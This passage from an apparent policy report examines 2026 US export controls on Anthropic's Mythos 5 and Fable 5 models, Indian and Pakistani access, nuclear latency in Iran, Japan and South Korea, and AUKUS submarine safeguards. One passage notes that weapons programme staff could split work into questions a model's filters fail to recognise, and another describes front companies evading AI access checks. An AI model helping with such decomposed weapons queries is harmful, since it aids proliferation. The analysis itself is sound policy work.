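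### From an American list to open sale

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Express Tribune's *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) counted around 100 organizations. All were American, according to Chatham House.

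Commerce drew its first line between the United States and everyone else. Access depended on the employer's nationality, so a Pakistani engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 while the British government's cyber defenders could not. Fable 5 stayed off the market. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, took this as a sign that officials were still wary of making such technology widely available, even with Anthropic's protections.

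Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement for exports and for releases to foreigners inside the United States. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available by invitation only, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to offer it to more organizations, including foreign ones.

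So officials still had a say over foreign access after the legal requirement ended. Similarly, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any published order. Leaders at the G7 summit in June had also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most capable models. That would have required a decision on India, at least, but Commerce never published a list of countries for Mythos.

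### India's assurance and the Pax Silica group

While the order was still in force, India asked Washington whether it could happen again. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, told the South China Morning Post on 25 June that the US had assured India that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

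This assurance is weaker than it sounds. Only the Indian side has described it, and Krishnan called it "an understanding" rather than an agreement. It concerns technology that India already has, so it did not promise anyone access to Mythos. The United States had also cut off Indian users of Fable 5 less than two weeks earlier. It withdrew the order five days later, which restored access for everyone affected, not just Indian users.

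Krishnan was in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to make supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals less dependent on China. The group is based on a non-binding declaration from December 2025, first signed by the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. India joined in February 2026 after its absence drew criticism at home. By the end of July the members also included the UAE, Qatar, the European Union, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and several European and Latin American countries. Pakistan and Iran have not joined.

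Pax Silica includes two of the three non-NPT nuclear states as trusted partners and excludes the third. Its membership matches American diplomacy better than treaty status or formal alliances do, but it poorly predicted access to Mythos. Only six of the 14 countries in the Financial Times list belonged to the group on 2 June. Seven members, including Israel, Singapore and the UAE, were neither on that list nor in the program's first round. Membership also did not protect any country from the June order.

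The table compares these decisions for the six states, with Britain added as a close ally and China as an adversary.

| State | Covered by the military-intelligence rule | On the June press list for Mythos Preview | Needed a license under the order of 12 June | Member of Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Yes | Yes | Since February 2026 |
| Pakistan | No | No | Yes | No |
| Israel | No | No | Yes | Founding member |
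| Iran | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | Founding member |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Yes | Founding member |
| Britain | No | No, but already had partners | Yes | Founding member |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### Access by December

Accounts differ on whether India had access to Mythos. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told the Press Trust of India in early June that fewer than ten government agencies and companies in India had secured access. But on 3 July Krishnan said that India was still negotiating with the Americans. On 13 July he repeated this and called US export restrictions a hurdle, although Lutnick had lifted the restrictions on Mythos two weeks earlier.

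Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic had selected Indian organizations in June but the government agencies were not yet connected. The agencies still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the order came within days. Some of the private companies may have started earlier. Krishnan's remark about a hurdle suggests either that he was describing American controls in general or that Washington's informal approval still mattered.

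*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, a report by the news agency IANS (2026), describes a "war room" where staff at India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, used other models to find and repair flaws while India sought access to Mythos. Officials estimated that these models offered 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities but did not explain how they arrived at the figure.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos by early November. Officials quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) planned to start slowly, so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". On 3 December, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reported that Anthropic would also open a lab in India for public services and scientific research,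 perhaps starting with government websites.

Five months passed between the June announcement and CERT-In's first use of the model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency probably had a shorter wait. The European Commission confirmed in September that the agency had access to Mythos 5, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). The eight weeks between the two reports could reflect less trust in India, or just slower paperwork.

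Among the other gray-zone states, South Korea has the best-documented access, because press reports in June named Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom as partners. The same reports included Japan but named no Japanese organization. Access to Mythos in Israel or Pakistan remains unconfirmed. People in both countries can buy Fable 5, so any disadvantage is limited to the restricted model.

### What the decisions tracked

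Anthropic's stated test was how much damage an attack on an organization's software would do. Pakistan is populous enough for some of its national systems to meet the 100-million mark. Israel has only about 10 million people, but its security companies sell software to customers around the world. The test therefore does not explain either country's absence from the June list. Anthropic may have found too few organizations there that met its security requirements, or it may have started where it already had customers. The American officials it worked with on the expansion may also have had a view on which countries to include.

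The government based its decisions on a different concern, that someone might use the models against American systems. A dispute with Anthropic may also have contributed. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after they disagreed over limits on military use. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had asked Anthropic to hold back the new models, without success. Chatham House describes the episode as a continuation of that dispute. If so, the June order is even weaker evidence of how Washington ranks foreign countries.

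These decisions are therefore weak evidence about how anyone would handle nuclear uplift. They suggest that Anthropic was willing to trust India's cyber agency, which defends computer networks, with a model that is good at hacking, and that the US government at least tolerated this. A request from the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, which designs India's warheads, would raise different questions, but no such request has become public.

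Cyber and weapons work are not completely separate. A state could use a strong hacking model to steal another country's weapons designs. Mythos 5 is also a general-purpose model, and Anthropic thinks that without protections it could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical and biological weapons. What CERT-In or any other partner could do with it outside cybersecurity depends on which protections remain on.

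### Unequal access between rivals

India now has a tool for finding software flaws, and Pakistan may not have it. Pakistan still gets some benefit, because its banks and ministries run much of the same commercial software as everyone else. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in that software, Pakistani users get the repair too. The first 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, but they were unlikely to check systems that only Pakistan uses, such as the software behind its tax office or power grid.

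Pakistani planners also cannot verify that India uses Mythos only for defense. If CERT-In finds a software flaw and keeps it secret, the flaw could help Indian hackers break into Pakistani networks. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, so offensive use is a realistic fear. If Pakistan's military leaders believed, even wrongly, that India could disrupt their nuclear command systems, they might spread out their weapons or plan to use them earlier in a crisis.

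The closest precedent for this kind of unequal treatment is India's 2008 exception from the rules on nuclear trade. In July 2008, Pakistan warned members of the IAEA's board that the deal could lead to an arms race in South Asia. From 2009, after failing to get the same treatment, it blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons. Pakistani diplomats argued that a ban would lock in India's larger stocks just as the exception was giving India access to imported uranium.

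It is harder to establish how much the exception itself changed Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistan was already building its second plutonium-production reactor before Washington and Delhi announced their deal in 2005, so some of the later growth would have happened anyway. Even if the exception had little effect on the number of warheads, it did lasting diplomatic damage by giving Pakistan a grievance to cite whenever other governments asked it to accept limits.

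Some Pakistanis already compare American restrictions on AI to earlier nuclear sanctions. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026) connects the June order to the Symington and Pressler amendments, American laws that cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program. The article argues that the United States shares knowledge with other countries but keeps the right to withdraw it. It adds that a Pakistani university with a research program built on an American model had just seen how quickly it could lose access to that model. Indian officials raised the same worry in Washington and received at least a verbal assurance.

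The comparison with 2008 is imperfect because uranium and AI help a weapons program in different ways. Imported uranium lets India use more of its own for weapons even if nobody misuses the imports, while CERT-In's access to Mythos does not free up fissile material in this way. Pakistan also has better substitutes for an AI model than it had for American or French reactors.

### Pakistan's alternatives

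The best substitutes are Chinese. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run a model without an account. The developer can't monitor or switch off these copies, and users can remove their filters. These open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically been much less effective than controls on physical goods.

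Anthropic wrote in June that many other companies would probably have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. India spent five of those months waiting for access. If that forecast is right, Pakistan's disadvantage could largely disappear by mid-2027 for models of that level, though American companies will have stronger ones by then. Running large models also requires advanced chips, which exporters need an American license to send to Pakistan.

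On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for exporters of open-source technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

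Under this draft, Pakistan could keep the open Chinese models it has already downloaded and continue using others online. It might need China's permission to install the strongest closed models on its own servers, as a military or nuclear laboratory would want to do. China would have reasons to agree, since it already supplies about four-fifths of Pakistan's imported arms and built most of Pakistan's nuclear power reactors. But Pakistan would then depend on a foreign government that could deny it the next version, much as it would with an American supplier.

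### Whether commercial access helps a weapons program

This may not matter much for nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan already know how to build them, and warhead designers would be reckless to type secrets into a model on a foreign company's servers, where the company may keep a record. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around its protections. If the designers want an AI model, they can run an open-weight one on computers at their own sites. A commercial account would help only where the best American model is better than that one, and only on questions harmless enough to send abroad.

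This argument is persuasive for the core of warhead design but less so for the ordinary engineering around it. A missile program needs software, supply planning and a lot of routine analysis, and staff can divide much of that into questions that a model's filters would have trouble recognizing as weapons work. Each answer might help only a little, but a program with thousands of employees could collect many of them, and Indian and Pakistani engineers can already do this with commercially available models.

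Restricting Mythos to a few Indian organizations therefore does little to limit help for either country's nuclear program. The argument would be weaker if an American company installed a strong model inside a foreign government's secure network, because staff there could use it with secret material. Anthropic already installs models this way for US agencies. For a country like India, the decision would then be which institution gets the model and who can check how its staff use it.

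## Iran, Japan and other states that could build a weapon

Iran, Japan and South Korea are not known to have nuclear weapons, but each could probably build one. A company deciding whether to open a strong model to one of these countries has to guess whether that country will do so, whereas India already has nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton count about thirty states that explored getting nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, most of which stopped.

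### How a state becomes latent and stays there

A country can become latent without trying, as a by-product of its nuclear power and space programs. Levite and Dalton put such a state more than two years from a weapon. They put a state that builds up the ability on purpose more than six months away, and one at what they call the threshold three to six months away. A state that has already made the separate parts is weeks or hours away.

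They call these times rough estimates. Japan does not fit the scale well because it is latent by their definition but could probably build a weapon within months.

Stopping short of a weapon has advantages. A government can satisfy both supporters and opponents of the bomb at home, ask other countries for protection or trade in return for restraint, and warn enemies that an attack would lead it to build a weapon. It can also say truthfully that it has not broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But keeping the ability to build a weapon costs money because, although fissile material keeps well, plants, staff and knowledge decline unless the government maintains them. A capable AI model might reduce that cost a little by helping new engineers learn what retired ones knew.

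To tell a civilian program from a weapons option, Levite and Dalton recommend looking at many signs together. The IAEA already checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. They would add three tests:

- *Compatibility* asks whether the size and timing of each activity fit its stated purpose.
- *Cohesion* asks whether separate activities fit together as a route to a weapon.
- *Consistency* asks whether the program has the ordinary features of a civilian one, such as safety rules and arrangements for liability.

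Iran's uranium enriched to 60% fails the first test because it had no plausible civilian use. Japan's plutonium partly passes. Japan plans to burn it as reactor fuel but has separated far more than its reactors have used.

### What other governments have done

Governments have tried to stop such programs with offers, threats and force. The cases below show how differently these attempts have ended.

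| State | How far it went | What other governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Explored weapons in the 1950s | The United States offered civilian nuclear cooperation and tacit protection | Gave up the effort |
| Italy | Began joint work with France and West Germany | NATO gave it a part in its nuclear sharing | Left the joint project |
| South Africa | Prepared a test site by 1977 | The United States and the Soviet Union pressed it to stop | Did not test, but secretly built weapons |
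| India | Exploded a device in 1974 | Exporting countries restricted nuclear trade | Waited years before making weapons, then tested them in 1998 |
| Iraq | Ran a secret program in the 1980s | Israel bombed a reactor in 1981; inspectors dismantled the program after the 1991 Gulf War | Ended without a weapon |

Offers of protection seem to have worked best on countries that already relied on the United States. Levite and Dalton caution that nobody can prove this, since a country that accepted a guarantee might have given up anyway. Force has also had mixed results. After the 1981 bombing, Iraq moved its effort underground and expanded it, and only a lost war and years of intrusive inspection ended it.

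Governments also tend to wait before attacking. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly drew a red line at uranium enriched to 20%. Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, and Israel attacked in 2025. Levite and Dalton think leaders delay because they hope for better information and fear that a strike would gain only a little time and convince the other side that it needs the bomb.

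### Iran's missing uranium

When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Most of it was enriched to 5% or less, a level suited to power reactors. The main concern was the 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms. ThePrint reported in February 2026 that this would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. The IAEA and Western governments then believed that most of it had survived.

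Since the 2025 attack, Iran and the IAEA have repeatedly failed to restore inspections. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, then agreed in Cairo that September to a new inspection procedure. It formally ended that agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution Iran objected to (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

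Since then, inspectors have reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran has kept them out of even the ten other declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes left undamaged, so bomb damage cannot explain the whole refusal, though fear of another attack might. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argues that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical reason prevents the inspectors' return, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

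An enrichment plant at Isfahan may be the biggest gap in what inspectors know about Iran's nuclear program. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters reported that in November 2026 inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The IAEA has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so it cannot rule out a small working plant somewhere. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency as "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The agency has not concluded that Iran diverted uranium.

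### Iran's treaty status in December 2026

Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The resolution passed 23 to 3, with eight abstentions and China, Russia and Niger opposed (Washington Examiner, *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*). The referral added no sanctions, and according to IntelliNews, Russia or China could veto any further step.

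Iranian lawmakers responded within days with a bill to leave the treaty, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By 23 November several versions were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's authorities, a senior lawmaker said in RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Parliament has debated withdrawal before without acting on it, and the final decision belongs to Iran's top leadership.

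Iran is defending its right to enrich uranium. Its mission in Vienna said on 6 December that no binding international instrument limits enrichment to 3%, according to PressTV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no such limit, but older Security Council resolutions, which the IAEA treats as in force, require Iran to suspend enrichment altogether. Britain, France and Germany brought those resolutions back in September 2025 through the "snapback" procedure of the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran, Russia and China say the procedure was invalid.

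### How long Iran would need

Published estimates of Iran's time to a weapon range from less than a week to three years, mainly because they measure different things.

| Date | Who gave it | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Obama administration | 2 to 3 months without the nuclear deal, at least a year with it | Enriching enough uranium for one weapon |
| July 2024 | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | 1 to 2 weeks | The same |
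| May 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than a week | The same |
| June 2025 | US officials quoted by CNN | Up to three years | Building a weapon and being able to deliver it |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon | A setback of one to two years | Damage from that June's strikes |

The enrichment estimates assumed that Iran would run its known plants openly and at full speed. The strikes wrecked those plants. The three-year figure covered much more of the job, including the weapons work that AI could help with most. Levite and Dalton add that foreign experts' estimates often reflect how an established nuclear power would do the work. A government in a hurry might accept a cruder weapon.

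The Pentagon's figure is hard to check. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) pointed out that inspectors had seen none of the damage, and that other intelligence assessments were less optimistic. An early American assessment leaked to the press put the delay at only months. An estimate today would also have to account for the 2026 strikes, where the uranium is, and whether Iran has centrifuges to enrich it further.

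How much time AI could save Iran depends on the same unknowns, because faster weapons work would help little if Iran first had to rebuild its enrichment plants.

### What sanctions settle

US sanctions forbid American AI companies to supply almost any goods, technology or services to Iran, whatever the state of its nuclear program. The ban includes sales through a third country if the seller has reason to know that Iran is the real customer. The Treasury allows some internet tools so that ordinary Iranians can communicate freely, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in the country. Even a complete and verified end to Iranian enrichment would not open the market by itself. When the 2015 nuclear deal lifted many sanctions in 2016, the United States kept most of its own trade ban.

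Sanctions are less useful when an Iranian organization hides its identity. A front company in Dubai or Istanbul can open an account and pay with a local card, and the AI developer may see no link to Iran. Iran's nuclear program has bought equipment through such companies for decades. An engineer could also use the account of a relative abroad. Developers can check payment details, ownership and locations, but a careful buyer can prepare for each check. Refusing every Iranian abroad would mostly punish students and emigrants, many of whom left because they oppose the government.

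American sanctions also cannot stop someone from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded, and Chinese developers do not have to follow the sanctions. The restored UN measures forbid all countries to help Iran's enrichment or missile work, but China does not recognize these measures, and they do not cover general-purpose chatbots. The Arms Control Association's *Averting a Nuclear Crisis with Iran Post-Snapback* explains that snapback formally ended the 2015 deal. A new agreement could eventually ease American sanctions too, and developers would then have to decide for themselves whether to allow access from Iran.

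### Why Japan is trusted

Japan cosponsored the September resolution against Iran, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It also has much more fissile material than Iran. The 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium in Japan would be enough for more than 1,000 weapons, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per weapon. Most of this plutonium came from power reactors, so it is not the kind weapons designers would prefer, but the IAEA applies the same figure to it.

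Japan reprocesses fuel because it has almost no uranium of its own and hoped to reuse the plutonium. Its large plant at Rokkasho could separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, but it has been under construction since 1993. In 2024 the operator postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. The government promised in 2018 to shrink the plutonium stock and to allow only as much reprocessing as its reactors need. The promise has had some effect, though slowly, and the stock has since fallen from about 47 tonnes to 44.

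Japan differs from Iran most clearly in its inspection record. Since 1999 it has applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA has concluded every year since the early 2000s that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. However, in 2003 Japan disclosed that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had 206 kilograms less plutonium than its records indicated. Japan stayed open to inspectors while it investigated. Officials eventually blamed most of the gap on calculation errors and waste, and reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms.

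Japan's political limits on nuclear weapons are less firm than its inspection agreements. In 1967, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed the principles in 1971, but they are a policy that a later government could change. Sato's government also had experts secretly study whether Japan should build a bomb. They concluded that it could, but that doing so would leave it isolated and less safe.

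In late 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government began to reconsider the principles, and Levite and Dalton wrote in July 2026 that the review was continuing. Takaichi had earlier questioned the third principle, which would stop the United States from bringing nuclear weapons into Japan in a crisis. Dropping it would make Japan more like Germany, which hosts American weapons and has none of its own. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons. The government replied that its policy had not changed. The review has met strong opposition in Japan.

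The United States also has some control over Japan's options. It gave advance consent to Japanese enrichment and reprocessing in a 1988 agreement, which either side has been able to end with six months' notice since 2018. Japan also imports its uranium on condition that the material is used only for peaceful purposes, and it depends on American protection against China and North Korea. Building a bomb would put much of this at risk.

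These are good reasons to trust Japan's present intentions, and they probably explain why it was in the top tier of the 2025 chip rule and on the June list for Mythos. No developer or American official appears to have published an assessment that weighs these reasons against Japan's technical ability to build a weapon. Japan may simply have benefited from its general standing as an ally. Including Japan still looks reasonable today, but much of the case for doing so depends on an alliance and a domestic consensus that could weaken within a few years.

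### South Korea and the limits of alliance

South Korea has a large nuclear power industry but no commercial plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, so it would need longer than Japan to obtain material for a weapon. It has long wanted the permission that Japan received in 1988. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, and approved Seoul's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Submarine fuel can be exempt from normal IAEA inspection while it is in military use, which would make South Korea's program harder for outsiders to assess.

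Nuclear weapons are much more popular with the public in South Korea than in Japan. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, 76% wanted South Korea to develop its own. Support tends to fall when pollsters mention sanctions or the possible loss of American troops. Only about a third of the South Korean experts and officials surveyed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2024 were in favor, and President Lee Jae-myung has rejected the idea. Levite and Dalton think the public campaign for latency still makes it harder for other countries to believe that South Korea's interest in enrichment is purely civilian.

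South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1970s under the military ruler Park Chung-hee and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that going ahead would endanger the whole security relationship with the United States, which had more than 40,000 troops in the country at the time. South Korea canceled the purchase in 1976.

Taiwan wanted the ability to build a weapon quickly, and Levite and Dalton write that its officials said so explicitly. American pressure stopped its reprocessing work in the 1970s, while the United States and Taiwan still had a defense treaty, but some work continued in secret. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut its main research reactor. The defense treaty had ended by then, but Taiwan still depended on American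 arms.

The United States has defended its friends while treating their weapons programs as a danger, though not every time. It quietly accepted Israel's arsenal after 1969, and it kept sending aid to Pakistan for most of the 1980s because it needed help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The Taiwanese case is the most uncomfortable for an AI developer. Taiwan was a close partner with inspectors on its territory, yet Washington learned a good deal of what Taiwan was doing from a spy. A company would have only public information and whatever it noticed on its own servers.

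### How fast a state can change course

International institutions usually take longer to respond than a state at the threshold would need to build a weapon. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025 and reported it to the Security Council almost 15 months later. The board took only five months to report Iran's earlier breach. The Security Council then took another five to pass its first resolution demanding a halt to enrichment, in July 2006, according to dates given by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

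Governments and companies usually take longer to notice a change and agree on what it means than to act once they have decided. The American order of June 2026, for example, cut off two Anthropic models worldwide in one evening.

Suppose a state needs six months to build a nuclear weapon and uses an AI model from the start. Other governments notice after two months, and the model's developer ends the state's access a month later. The state has had the model for half the project, and it keeps the answers, the software and the skills its staff gained. If the model was installed on the state's own computers, the developer may not be able to stop the state from using it for the remaining three months.

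Some of the useful work could also happen years before a government decides to build a weapon, because a country can improve its simulations, machine tools and rockets for civilian reasons. A developer that waits for a government to announce a bomb program will therefore be too late to prevent much of the help. But cutting off a country on suspicion alone could deprive an ally of tools it needs to defend its computer networks. If that ally already doubted American protection, it would also have one more reason to want a bomb.

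### Events that could trigger a review

A developer could instead decide in advance which events should make it review a country's access. Most of the events below are public or are soon reported in the press, and each can be misleading.

| Event | Why it matters | How it could be a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The state gives notice that it will leave the NPT | Its promise not to build weapons ends in three months | It may be bargaining: North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect |
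| It expels inspectors or shuts them out | It can move material unseen | War may be the reason: the IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025 for their safety |
| It enriches uranium above 20% or separates plutonium without a matching civilian need | These activities have few peaceful uses | The material may be for research reactors or submarines |
| Inspectors cannot account for some material | The state may have diverted it | Measurements may be wrong, as they mostly were at Tokai |
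| It changes its nuclear laws or doctrine | A political barrier has fallen | It may only want to host an ally's weapons; Finland dropped a blanket legal ban in June 2026 and has announced no program |
| It prepares a test site | It may be close to a working device | Brazil dug two test shafts, never used them and sealed one in 1990 |
| Its protector threatens to leave | It has a new reason to want weapons | Most worried allies have not built any |

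Withdrawal from the treaty is the easiest of these events to recognize, but it may come late, because a state could finish much of its preparation while still a member. A test site appears even later. High enrichment and blocked inspections can give earlier warning, but they take more judgment to interpret. A changed law or a nervous ally shows why a state might want weapons but is little evidence that it has started to build them.

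Several events together are more informative than any one alone. Iran has enriched uranium to 60%, shut out inspectors and left its uranium unaccounted for, and its lawmakers have drafted bills to leave the treaty. Japan's large plutonium stock and its policy review would each justify some scrutiny, but inspectors still have full access and can see where the plutonium in Japan is. A rule that reacted to every event would have put Japan under review in 2003 and again in 2025. That might be acceptable if a review meant asking questions before cutting off access.

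Some programs would trigger none of these events until very late. In the 1980s Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and reported no problem. Its weapons scientists were working elsewhere, including in uninspected buildings at the same nuclear center.

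## What AUKUS and other defence partnerships change

A government can lawfully take nuclear material out of routine inspection if it uses the material to power a submarine. No state without nuclear weapons has done this yet, but Australia plans to, with American and British help, under the AUKUS partnership the three countries announced in September 2021. The plan complicates any threshold on state programs, because Australia's submarine program is military and nuclear but is not a weapons program.

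### Where the two pillars stand

Under Pillar 1, the submarine plan, Australia intends to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. It will buy three second-hand American boats from 2032, according to Space War's *US submarine group to arrive in Australia this year*. The rest will be a new class, SSN-AUKUS, built at Osborne in South Australia. From 2027, before any of these arrive, American and British submarines will take turns operating from a base near Perth. In October the Pentagon chose USS Colorado to go first, according to Ceder (2026), in *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*.

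Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles, insists in an interview that the plan is on schedule (The Jakarta Post, *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says*, 2026). In November, an unofficial inquiry found the delivery dates "most likely" unachievable and called for Australia to end Pillar 1 at once, according to a Xinhua story reposted by nuclear-news (*Inquiry urges Australian gov’t to terminate AUKUS pact*, 2026). *Undersea power* (2026), from the Australian defense think tank ASPI, argues that the cost of A$368 billion over 30 years is manageable, at about 1.6% of federal spending. This debate is mostly about money and dates, but the important point for nuclear inspectors is that Australia is not due to own any submarine fuel for about six years.

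AUKUS Pillar 2 is joint work on military technology, including AI, drones, cyber tools and hypersonic missiles. Its known AI projects are fairly narrow. In 2023, for example, the partners agreed to use common software to analyze sonar data from their patrol aircraft. In October 2026, they tested autonomous and crewed vessels together off California (Singsit, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, 2026). ASPI's policy brief *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (December 2026) warns that successful experiments do not by themselves give the armed forces anything they can use.

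### How the nuclear arrangement works

The three AUKUS governments signed a treaty on naval reactors in August 2024. Its text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024). The treaty entered into force in January 2025, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *Treaty brings SSN-AUKUS a step closer* (2025), and runs until the end of 2075.

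The treaty lets the partners share reactor information now and lets Britain and the United States sell Australia complete propulsion plants later. The American boats will arrive with their reactors, and Britain will supply equipment for SSN-AUKUS. Australia will buy the uranium already inside "complete, welded Power Units". The units in SSN-AUKUS will never need refueling, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements*.

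American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, so the fuel in these reactors would be useful to a weapons program. The AUKUS partners say that removing the fuel would be extremely difficult. Australia would then have to process it chemically in plants that it does not have and says it will not seek.

Australia has also accepted legal limits. It may not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess spent fuel for naval propulsion, and it may not use anything it receives for research on a nuclear explosive. Its nuclear-powered submarines may carry only conventional weapons. If Australia leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, seriously breaches it or tests a nuclear device, its partners can stop cooperating and demand back everything they supplied. A government that had decided to build a bomb might refuse to return it, but would then have to run its submarines without foreign parts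 or support.

The fuel can leave routine inspection because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA safeguards only on peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but does not ban military reactors. Article 14 of Australia's agreement with the IAEA, reproduced in IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Australia and the Agency* (1974), sets the procedure:

1. Australia tells the agency about the planned activity. It confirms that the material is not under a promise of peaceful use and that it will not use the material for weapons.
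2. Australia and the agency agree on when IAEA safeguards will stop applying and what Australia must report.
3. While the material is exempt, the agency must know its total quantity and composition. The arrangement may not give the agency military secrets or a right to approve the activity.
4. IAEA safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

Australia and the agency have not finished step 2. In June 2026 they were still discussing how to account for the material and inspect the new sites. Meanwhile, inspectors have visited locations connected with the program and taken environmental samples. Under the 2024 treaty, Australia cannot receive any nuclear material until the arrangement is in place.

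Britain and the United States must also accept the terms, and they want to keep reactor designs secret from the IAEA. So inspectors will probably have to confirm that a sealed unit is intact and in the right place without learning much about what is inside. The Australian Submarine Agency's *Understanding Among the Government of Australia, the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) commits the partners to the aim of keeping the IAEA able to verify that Australia has diverted nothing to weapons. Whether the IAEA can do so will depend on details not yet settled.

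### The argument over precedent

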